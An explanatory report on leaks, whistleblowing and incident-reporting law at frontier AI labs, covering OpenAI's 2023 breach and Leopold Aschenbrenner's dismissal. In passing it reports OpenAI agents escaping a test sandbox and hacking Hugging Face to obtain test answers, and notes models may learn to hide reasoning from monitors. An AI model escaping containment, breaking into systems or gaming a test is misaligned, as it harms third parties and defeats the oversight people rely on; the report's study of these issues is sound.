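# Leaks, security concerns and the right to warn: disputes between AI labs and their staff, 2023 to 2026

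## What AI labs keep secret and what their employees may disclose

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, withhold their finished models, the methods behind them, their plans, and part of what they learn about dangers from their own tests. Some of their employees think governments or the public need some of that information to judge the risks, and they often consider a disclosure a warning when their employer calls it a leak. Since 2023 this disagreement has led to leaked documents, dismissals, an open letter and new laws.

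By one measure, developers have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reported an average openness score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The 2025 edition used some new indicators and covered new companies, which may explain part of the fall. Developers do accept that outsiders have some claim to information. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to be open about their safety measures unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Under the commitments, they should still share what they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". This wording leaves each company to decide when an exception applies, and much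 of the dispute with staff is about that decision.

### What the labs hold back

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that expense and could run the stolen model without monitoring or restrictions for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words). Criminals and hostile states are the obvious beneficiaries. Outsiders seldom need a copy of a model to judge its risks, though an auditor may need to examine it closely. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) ranks this kind of technical access as the most dangerous to grant, but warns that an auditor without it cannot give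 assurance about the model itself.

A model's architecture (its internal design) and training methods contain much less information than its weights. As RAND pointed out, an engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in their head. Many more people also need to know the architecture than need to read the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consulted 20 experts, some of whom said that even the field's most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A stolen method is useful only to someone with chips, data and engineers, so the likely thieves are rival developers, states, or people who would sell to them. But a thief with those resources can also apply the method to every later model.

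An outsider can usually assess a model without knowing how it was trained, but there are exceptions because a training method can itself create a danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed, cites OpenAI research on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If developers use a monitor of that reasoning in training, the model may learn to hide its intentions. Both rivals and people who rely on the monitor would therefore want to know exactly how a lab trains such a model.

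Product plans include release dates, coming training runs and how a company divides its computing power. Rivals are the main group that could exploit them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a study of models that developers use inside the company, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) concede that disclosure could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. Competitors could also speed up their own work if they learned that a lab had moved much of its computing power to its own research. Yet a regulator could use the same figures to judge how fast the lab is automating that research. The paper recommends publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators, or to third parties who sign confidentiality agreements.

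Safety test results are less commercially useful to a rival but more useful to someone who wants to do harm. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the results of biological safety tests by how widely they should be shared. It would make general methods and headline findings public, and limit detailed threat scenarios and interpretation to trusted networks of researchers, agencies and other developers. Specific vulnerabilities would stay with the few people who can act on them until the developer has fixed the fault or a set period, perhaps 12 months, has passed. The brief also allows that when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. A cautious developer therefore has most reason to withhold the results that regulators, customers and independent scientists would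 most want to see.

Labs also have reason to keep weaknesses in their own security secret. A description of an unrepaired vulnerability could help a thief, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) could use it to evade its safeguards. Governments also have an interest in labs' security, since a theft would affect people beyond the company's shareholders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether leading developers have adopted measures such as access controls and insider-threat detection. An outsider can help find weaknesses without publishing the details. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

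### What binds the staff

Employees at these companies sign confidentiality agreements, usually when they are hired. These forbid them to disclose whatever the contract defines as confidential, which commonly covers far more than trade secrets. A trade secret must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. An embarrassing email about a skipped safety test may be confidential without being a trade secret. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the agreement can deter people even when a court might well set it aside. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says employees may also hesitate to speak to outside reviewers for fear of breaching their contracts.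 In California, section 232.5 of the Labor Code, in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), forbids employers to stop staff from disclosing working conditions, but does not permit staff to disclose trade secrets.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of a company, even criticism based on public information, which a confidentiality agreement does not cover. Someone who has signed one can breach it by quoting a newspaper and adding that the company behaved badly. OpenAI included such a term in the exit papers it gave departing staff, a practice that became public in 2024.

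Employees also have a financial reason to keep these promises. AI companies pay them partly in equity (shares or similar rights), which they earn, or "vest", in stages. An employee who loses the job normally loses any unvested equity. Under some contracts, a former employee can also lose vested equity by refusing to sign a new agreement or by breaking one. Vested equity can be most of a person's wealth after several years at a fast-growing company.

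Employment in almost all of the United States is at will by default, which means that either side may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. An AI company therefore does not have to prove that a researcher leaked anything before dismissing them. A researcher who believes the stated reason is a pretext generally has to show that the real reason was unlawful, and the company holds most of the records that would settle the matter.

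### Leaks and whistleblowing

Here, a leak is any disclosure of company information that the company did not authorise, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure to someone able to act on it, meant to expose wrongdoing or danger. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a common definition that covers "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices", so exposing a legal practice can count as whistleblowing. A disclosure can be both a leak and whistleblowing.

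In a hypothetical case, a safety tester at an AI company writes a four-page memo. On the first page, she describes how the company's next model gave useful help with growing a dangerous virus after a small change in the wording of a request. On the second, she gives the wording that worked. On the third, she records that her managers read the result and kept the launch date. The fourth page is about the architecture of a later model.

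If she sends all four pages to a friend at a rival company in the hope of getting a job there, that is a leak but not whistleblowing. If she gives the first and third pages to the board through the company's hotline, she has blown the whistle without leaking anything, because the company authorises that route. Taking the same two pages to a government office that deals with biological threats is clearly whistleblowing, but it is also a leak unless the company permits such reports.

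Giving the memo to a newspaper is a harder case. A reporter cannot stop the launch, though public anger might, so it is debatable whether a reporter counts as "someone able to act". If the reporter prints the whole memo, readers learn of the danger, but anyone who wants the virus gets the working request and rivals get the design. Printing only the first and third pages would do much less harm, though the company could still object that the launch date was confidential and that a summary would have been enough.

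Her purpose is the hardest thing to establish. She may be frightened by the virus and also angry that someone else was promoted. An employer who wants to discredit her will emphasize the promotion, but her motive does not change what the model did in the test.

### What the law protects

Most of the people who work on frontier models are in California, and the Institute for Law & AI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for them. The section, as reproduced by FindLaw, forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of a statute, rule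 or regulation. An employer who retaliates can owe a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, on top of other remedies.

The list does not include the press or independent researchers. The section also does not stop employers from acting against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people from lawsuits and prosecution under trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Motive therefore matters under the federal act, while protection under the California section depends on what the employee reasonably believed.

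Both provisions depend on a suspected breach of law. If the tester brings her first and third pages to the government office, section 1102.5 does not cover her unless some law forbids the company to launch a model that helps people grow viruses. The Institute uses a very similar example to show this gap. If the company has also told its investors that the tests found nothing, she might have some protection for reporting the fraud on investors and still have none for reporting the catastrophic risk. The law professor Geoffrey Rapp made this point about employees in her position in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*.

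This gap is the starting point of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because these protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, thinks the gap is narrower. He told TechTarget that about 45 states, including California, recognise a public-policy exception to at-will employment, a rule made by judges that bars employers from dismissing someone for a reason that offends a clearly established public policy. Kohn thinks the exception should protect an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe, without proof that any law was broken. The Institute for Law & AI accepts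 that whistleblowing in the interest of public safety often qualifies, but stresses that it is hard to predict what a particular court will decide. The institute's point seems stronger, because an employee has to choose before speaking, and an argument that might win in court after the dismissal offers little security to someone with a mortgage and unvested shares. A statute can give firmer protection. Illinois now protects any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, but few frontier developers' staff work there.

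If the law protected every disclosure, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's methods or model weights under the guise of whistleblowing. A public description of a dangerous capability might also help others copy it. California has since taken a narrower approach with a September 2025 act that protects certain reports of "catastrophic risks", as OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes.

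### OpenAI's board and its Superalignment team

Employees who have no safe legal way to raise a concern depend on the people who run the company. OpenAI had an unusual structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation and later opened a for-profit subsidiary under its chief executive, Sam Altman, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. The board removed Altman in November 2023, and he soon returned. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, reportedly played a key part in the attempt to remove Altman and then supported his return, according to Silicon UK. Altman regained his seat on the board in March 2024. The signatories of the June letter, most of them current or former OpenAI staff, wrote that they did not trust "bespoke structures of corporate governance" to ensure oversight.

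Sutskever also led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, which worked on keeping a future AI far more intelligent than people under human control. In December 2023, the team published its first results, on a method that might let humans supervise such a system. Both men had left OpenAI by the time the letter appeared, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted.

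## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging

Early in 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of the company's AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The public learned of the breach through a leak, when the New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024. The article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), relied on two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive.

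According to the two sources, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They decided not to go public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

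Some employees feared that China or another foreign adversary could steal technology that might one day endanger the United States, and they questioned how seriously OpenAI took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, later sent the board a memo about the risk of foreign theft.

Nobody has published which designs the intruder took, so outsiders cannot estimate the damage. However, a staff forum can hold more design detail than any one engineer could remember.

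In March 2023, at about the same time as the messaging breach, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see titles from other users' chat histories. This separate exposure affected customers and involved no intruder, and OpenAI disclosed it within days. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) covered the messaging breach alongside another unrelated flaw that an engineer had pointed out that week. The ChatGPT app for Mac stored conversations unencrypted, which OpenAI then fixed.

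### What OpenAI confirmed

Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company disagreed with Aschenbrenner's account of its security, "notably this incident". She added that OpenAI had addressed the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Her published statement did not cover what the intruder took, which systems stayed secure, who the intruder was, or why executives kept quiet, so those details rest on the two unnamed sources.

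Later coverage added little independent evidence. Dey and Timsina summarised the Times report for Reuters, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to their request for comment. The Star's shortened version of the Times article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, left out the end of Bourgeois's statement, which contained the company's acknowledgement. In ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko called the details "not yet confirmed by OpenAI", though he thought the incident had probably happened. The article also reported that the breach was not believed to have exposed any algorithms. The Times did not report this, and it is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details.

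The anonymous account of the all-hands meeting is more reliable than the claim about the intruder's identity. Many employees would have heard what executives said at the meeting, and OpenAI could easily have corrected a false account. On the intruder's identity, the sources reported only what executives believed, and the basis for that belief is not public. The forum's access logs and the findings of OpenAI's own investigation would help settle the question. The Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article acknowledged, but Bourgeois's statement did not dispute the main facts.

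### The case for and against telling outsiders

Companies notify customers of a breach partly so that customers can protect themselves, for example by changing a password. If the intruder took only design details, OpenAI's customers had nothing to change. An announcement might also have encouraged other hackers to attack the same forum. And the models of the time were probably not very dangerous if stolen. The Times cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper that theft of her company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society.

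These arguments are about what the intruder took in 2023, but the employees were worried about what a better-equipped intruder might take later, when the models were more capable. Foreign states do attack technology companies. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified about Chinese hackers who had used the company's systems to attack federal government networks. Other AI developers might also have checked their own messaging systems if they had known about the breach.

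OpenAI could have told the FBI without telling the public. Executives made no announcement because no customer data was taken, but that has little bearing on whether to report the breach to the FBI. Their belief that the intruder was a private individual was also a weak reason not to report it, since breaking into a company's systems is a crime whoever does it, and a private individual can sell what they steal. The FBI was also better able than OpenAI to find out whether the intruder had ties to a foreign government. An investigation would have taken up staff time and might have given agents access to sensitive records. Even so, the case for not telling the FBI looks much weaker than the case for not telling the public.

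OpenAI acted differently three years later, when its own AI agents broke into another company. A spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### What the law required in 2023

California requires companies to notify people when hackers obtain certain personal information about them, such as a name with a Social Security number, or a login with its password. The requirement does not cover notes on the design of a language model. If employees had posted such personal information in the forum, OpenAI might have had to notify them, but nobody has reported that they did.

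Securities rules did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach either. In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material to investors. The breach came before the rule, and OpenAI was not a listed company. Fraud rules apply to private share sales, so a false assurance to investors about security could have been unlawful, but no such assurance has come to light. American law also does not generally require hacked companies to notify the FBI.

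On the reported facts, OpenAI was free not to disclose the breach. That conclusion depends on the company's own finding that the intruder took no personal data, and no outside body is known to have checked that finding.

### Whether California would require a report today

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 2023 breach fits none of the four parts of the act's definition of a critical safety incident, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

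| Critical safety incident | The 2023 breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | The intruder took design details, not weights, and no one is known to have come to harm |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No model caused the theft |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI did not lose control of a model |
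| A frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | A person, not a model, got past the controls |

Copying messages from a forum does not fall under the act's catastrophic-risk category, whatever the messages are worth. The category's threshold includes more than a billion dollars of damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, and a lawyer might argue that stolen designs could be worth that much. But the loss must also come from an incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

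The wording on weights matters more for future thefts. Under this definition, if a thief copied a complete frontier model, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that three of the four categories require actual harm, and that laws in New York and Illinois define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft reportable even when it has harmed nobody.

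An incident in July 2026 showed how narrowly California officials read SB 53. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only tests designed to elicit deception, a reading that seems closer to the text. They still doubted that it was reportable, mainly because it was hard to show that the incident had materially increased catastrophic risk.

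Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". This is an official's view, not a court ruling. But if the state did not want a report when a developer's own models hacked another company, it would be very unlikely to require one for a human intruder who read a staff forum.

The public would not have learned much from a report in any case. The codified text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the governor and legislators may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without naming the companies.

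SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. It does not require them to describe how they protect architectures or training methods, so a developer could comply without mentioning the security of its messaging systems.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires these providers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It also requires them to protect their models and physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

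The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists these as death or serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Stolen designs might count as damage to property, but a staff forum is not an AI system, and no model malfunctioned. *Recital 115* of the act supports this reading, since it mentions unauthorised access and model theft under the duty to protect a model, not the duty to report.

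The EU's code of practice, which providers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the act, is less clear. OpenAI has signed it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code gives signatories five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", but only if the involvement of the provider's model led to the breach, directly or indirectly. This would include an AI agent hacking a company, but normally not a person reading employees' messages, as in the 2023 breach.

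A broader interpretation is possible but hard to sustain. The code's glossary defines exfiltration to include an unauthorised person's access to weights "or associated assets". People can steal weights without the model's help, so perhaps a model is "involved" in a breach simply because someone steals it. Design notes could then count as associated assets. But the glossary refers to assets taken from "secure storage", which hardly describes a discussion forum. It also gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, so the breach would still have to be a serious incident under the act. OpenAI could probably justify not reporting the same breach today, though with less confidence than in California.

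The AI Office might still find out in another way. Signatories must defend their models against attackers about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A lone individual would normally be less capable than that, so a company breached by one would have reason to re-examine its defences. It might conclude that it could no longer justify its model's risks as acceptable. It would then have to update its safety report on the model and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. This would depend largely on the company's own assessment, and a breach confined to a forum might not prompt an update.

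### Proposals for a wider duty

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address the Hugging Face hack, but would not cover an outsider who steals OpenAI's own information, as the 2023 intruder did.

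Arnold and Llerena's proposal comes closer, suggesting that developers should report unexpected information that reveals safety or security failures, even when no one has been harmed. A theft of important design details would plausibly qualify. But companies face frequent intrusion attempts, so a duty this broad could be burdensome, and a government file of their weaknesses would itself be a target for theft. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden with short initial notices, periodic reports for less urgent events and clear confidentiality rules. Under the EU's code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which could make companies more willing to report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to European data-protection law, under which a company that reports a breach does not automatically face a penalty.

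A narrower rule could require developers to confidentially notify a government security agency when someone steals model weights or important unpublished designs. It would have covered the 2023 breach if the stolen details were important enough, without requiring OpenAI to tell its competitors anything. The government would probably hear of a disaster that killed more than 50 people even if the developer didn't report it, but it had no such chance of hearing about the forum breach, which the press did not report for more than a year.

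## The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and told staff that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a document of ideas he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, and that he would have received only a warning if he had not already been given one over his memo about foreign theft. Most of the public information about the case comes from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 4 June 2024. OpenAI has denied his main claim but has published no records.

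### From the memo to the dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, some months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded the charitable foundation where Aschenbrenner had worked. He joined the Superalignment team. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, collected mixed memories of him from former colleagues. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired how he took up a neglected proposal to watermark ChatGPT's text. A researcher still at OpenAI was alarmed by his readiness to annoy senior people in meetings.

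In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the company's most important algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, and says most of them found it helpful. A few weeks later, by his account, there was a "major security incident", which he did not describe. He then sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days, he says, managers made it very clear they were unhappy, apparently because the board had started pressing them about security.

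He says the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board, and that someone there told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. If the memo only asked for better protection of the weights, that was a bizarre response. But the department would have had a real concern if the memo proposed treating Chinese employees differently, since federal and California law, as The Star noted, forbid OpenAI to exclude people from jobs because of their nationality. Nobody has published the memo, and OpenAI has not publicly addressed the remark.

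Sending the memo to directors was whistleblowing but not a leak, since the board was part of OpenAI and had the power to act. Patel suggested that the company might defend its warning to Aschenbrenner by saying he had bypassed the chain of command. Many companies want staff to raise complaints with their managers first, but he had done that. The directors' job was to hold managers to OpenAI's mission, and they could hardly do it if they heard only what those managers chose to pass on.

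During the attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign. Aschenbrenner was one of the few who did not, "despite pressure to do so". He told Patel that the directors had probably lost too much trust to stay, but that the letter should have called for an independent board to replace them. He also questioned whether OpenAI should work with authoritarian governments to build the infrastructure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

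In spring 2024, a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that "quickly turned adversarial". He says the lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how secure AGI should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. The company had searched all his digital files, and he says it found the leak that way.

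The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The site cited one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation and could not say what either man had leaked. It called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the move against Altman. *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024) summarised the report on 12 April. That date fits Aschenbrenner's account. He told Patel, shortly after Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in mid-May, that the lawyer had approached him "a bit over a month ago".

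### Pavel Izmailov

Very little is known about Izmailov's case. He had moved from the Superalignment team to work on reasoning, and he and Aschenbrenner both co-wrote the team's first paper. According to Silicon UK, The Information reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation but did not specify whether the two men were accused of the same disclosure. Izmailov has given no known public account, and Aschenbrenner did not mention him when he described his dismissal to Patel.

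The one reported allegation against Izmailov rests on a single anonymous source, and there is too little evidence to judge whether it was true. He later went to work at Anthropic, a rival lab, on ways to supervise advanced AI. His hiring does not show that he was innocent, since Anthropic may have known no more about the allegation than the public did. The pairing of his case with Aschenbrenner's does not show that both men lost their jobs for political reasons.

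### The document and the other grounds

Aschenbrenner described the shared document as brainstorming about the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He wrote it in a day, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, and sent it to three external researchers for feedback. He says he first checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still linked to internal slides, but the researchers could not open them.

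Aschenbrenner and others pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential in the document. By his account, the company pointed to a line "about planning for AGI by 2027-2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness". He answered that OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon when it announced Superalignment, and that Altman said similar things in public all the time.

This argument is stronger for the dates than for the rest of the line. Four years from July 2023 is the middle of 2027, so a rival would have learned little from the date range. But a public goal of solving a research problem in four years differs somewhat from an internal plan that assumes AGI will arrive by then. If the line meant that OpenAI had set no timelines for its own preparedness, that might have been new to outsiders and embarrassing. It would also have been risk-related information that outside safety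 researchers could use. It is hard to say more without the text.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also gave him other grounds. One was that he had been "unforthcoming" in the investigation, because he could not at first remember who had received the document. He explained that it was more than six months old by then and had seemed unimportant. He had also shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email account, so the company could look up the recipients and he could not easily have hidden them.

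Another ground for the dismissal was that he had engaged on policy in a way OpenAI disliked. The company cited his conversations with a couple of outside researchers, one at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project, and a private message he had sent to a colleague five or six months earlier. Aschenbrenner believed OpenAI's norms allowed staff to discuss such broad questions with people in the field.

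The last ground was the memo. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked whether the company had objected to his sharing it with the board, Aschenbrenner specified that OpenAI meant the earlier warning he had received for doing so. He distinguished this from the leak allegation, which concerned only the brainstorming document.

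### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Hemmadi's request for comment in April. It did not respond to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, which covered the Patel interview in June. More than a week after the interview, the blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that the company had not responded, but OpenAI did issue a denial to the press.

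OpenAI gave its fullest denial in a statement from a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, to the New York Times for its July article on the messaging breach. She said OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised while he worked there, but "this did not lead to his separation". She said the company shared his commitment to building safe AGI, but "we disagree with many of the claims he has since made about our work", including his account of its security and of the breach. Goldman, drawing on earlier news reports, added that OpenAI also denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised with the board led to his departure, and that it disputed his account of how he came to leave.

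Bourgeois did not say what Aschenbrenner had leaked or whether the company had warned him over the memo. She also did not address his account of what OpenAI told him when it fired him. These omissions are not an admission, because employers often avoid discussing former employees for privacy reasons and to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have evidence that it has chosen not to release.

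Her denial can also be reconciled with his account. OpenAI could believe that it fired him for the leak, and that his security concerns had nothing to do with it, while punishing the leak more harshly because he had already received a warning. In that case, the memo would still have contributed to his dismissal, because the warning was for sending it to the board.

### Which security incident he meant

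Several reports assumed that the early-2023 breach prompted Aschenbrenner to go to the board. Fortune (2024) wrote that the breach "led" him to send the memo. The Star's version of the Times article put the memo after the breach and said he had "alluded to" the breach on a podcast. But Aschenbrenner says he was working at OpenAI when the incident occurred and had written the memo a few weeks before it. If Bourgeois was right that OpenAI had dealt with the breach before Aschenbrenner joined, the breach cannot have been the incident in his account.

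Other evidence also suggests that he arrived after the breach. Patel called him part of the initial Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023. Aschenbrenner said he was "right before my cliff" when he lost his job. A cliff is the date when an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after they start. If OpenAI used the usual period, he started no earlier than about April 2023, the month when executives told staff about the breach. No source gives his exact start date or places him at the company when the intruder got in.

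A footnote at the words "major security incident" in Patel's transcript says that an item previously linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote does not identify the item, so it does not rule out the 2023 breach.

On the published evidence, Aschenbrenner probably meant another incident later in 2023, which neither he nor OpenAI has described. If so, directors had a new reason to take the memo seriously when they received it. But the Times may have had unpublished information from its sources, or Aschenbrenner may have confused the order of events, or heard about the old breach late and remembered it as new.

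### Was the leak a pretext?

Aschenbrenner's strongest evidence that the leak was a pretext is his claim that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if not for the memo. If OpenAI did say this, the leak was at most part of the reason for his dismissal. The lawyer's questions about loyalty also suggest a pretext, because Aschenbrenner's opinion of government involvement in AGI would do little to establish who had received a Google Doc.

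By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI questioned him about his opinions and searched everything he had written before it had a leak to accuse him of. Thezvi compared this to a fishing expedition and judged that the leak was "at best a pretext" if Aschenbrenner's statements were true and complete, but stressed that this was only one side of the story. The investigation would look different if OpenAI already suspected a leak when it began. Two researchers lost their jobs at about the same time, as might happen if the company was trying to trace leaked information. A lawyer looking for a source might reasonably have asked what Aschenbrenner was doing in November 2023, when journalists were publishing a great deal about the board crisis, but the search for a source would not explain the questions about AGI policy.

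Whether the document was a leak depends on whether OpenAI had authorised its disclosure. An established practice that managers knew about and accepted could amount to authorisation, so the best test of the allegation is probably whether other staff shared similar documents. Aschenbrenner says that it was "totally normal" at the time to send safety ideas to outside researchers, and that a few dozen former colleagues he told about the dismissal reacted with disbelief. But they heard the story from him, and any who disagreed may not have said so. His redaction of the cluster shows care, but it also shows that he thought the internal version contained something outsiders should not see, and that he decided for himself what they could.

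Goldman reported a more serious allegation about his discretion. Multiple researchers said that at a holiday party, Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train and run models) OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard the remark. Both Aschenbrenner and Wang denied the exchange. Goldman also reported that it had nothing to do with the dismissal, so it bears only on how far to trust Aschenbrenner's account of the care he took.

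Aschenbrenner says he was promoted, with warm praise from Sutskever, only a few months before he lost his job. This makes poor work an unlikely explanation. If the promotion came after the warning over the memo, it also suggests that the company had not yet decided to dismiss him. Sutskever lost much of his influence after November 2023, so his recommendation may have meant less by the spring.

Thezvi also found the timing suspicious, because OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his first shares would have vested and then offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed its exit papers. He refused. Dismissing an employee just before shares vest gives a company bargaining power, but companies also have an ordinary reason to settle doubts about an employee before then. His refusal is some evidence that he was sincere, though he had other prospects. Two months after the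 dismissal, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on AGI and national security, and launched an investment fund based on its ideas. Some former colleagues suspected that he had been preparing both while at OpenAI, according to Goldman.

His account makes it likely that the document was not the only reason OpenAI fired him, but it is less clear that the memo was another reason. He had also refused to sign the staff letter, was close to Sutskever and kept challenging managers on policy. He told Patel that OpenAI could reasonably have parted ways with him openly because it no longer trusted him to "toe the company line". If that was the real reason, the leak may have been a pretext, but the dismissal may still have been lawful, because California employers can generally fire someone for disloyalty in a boardroom dispute.

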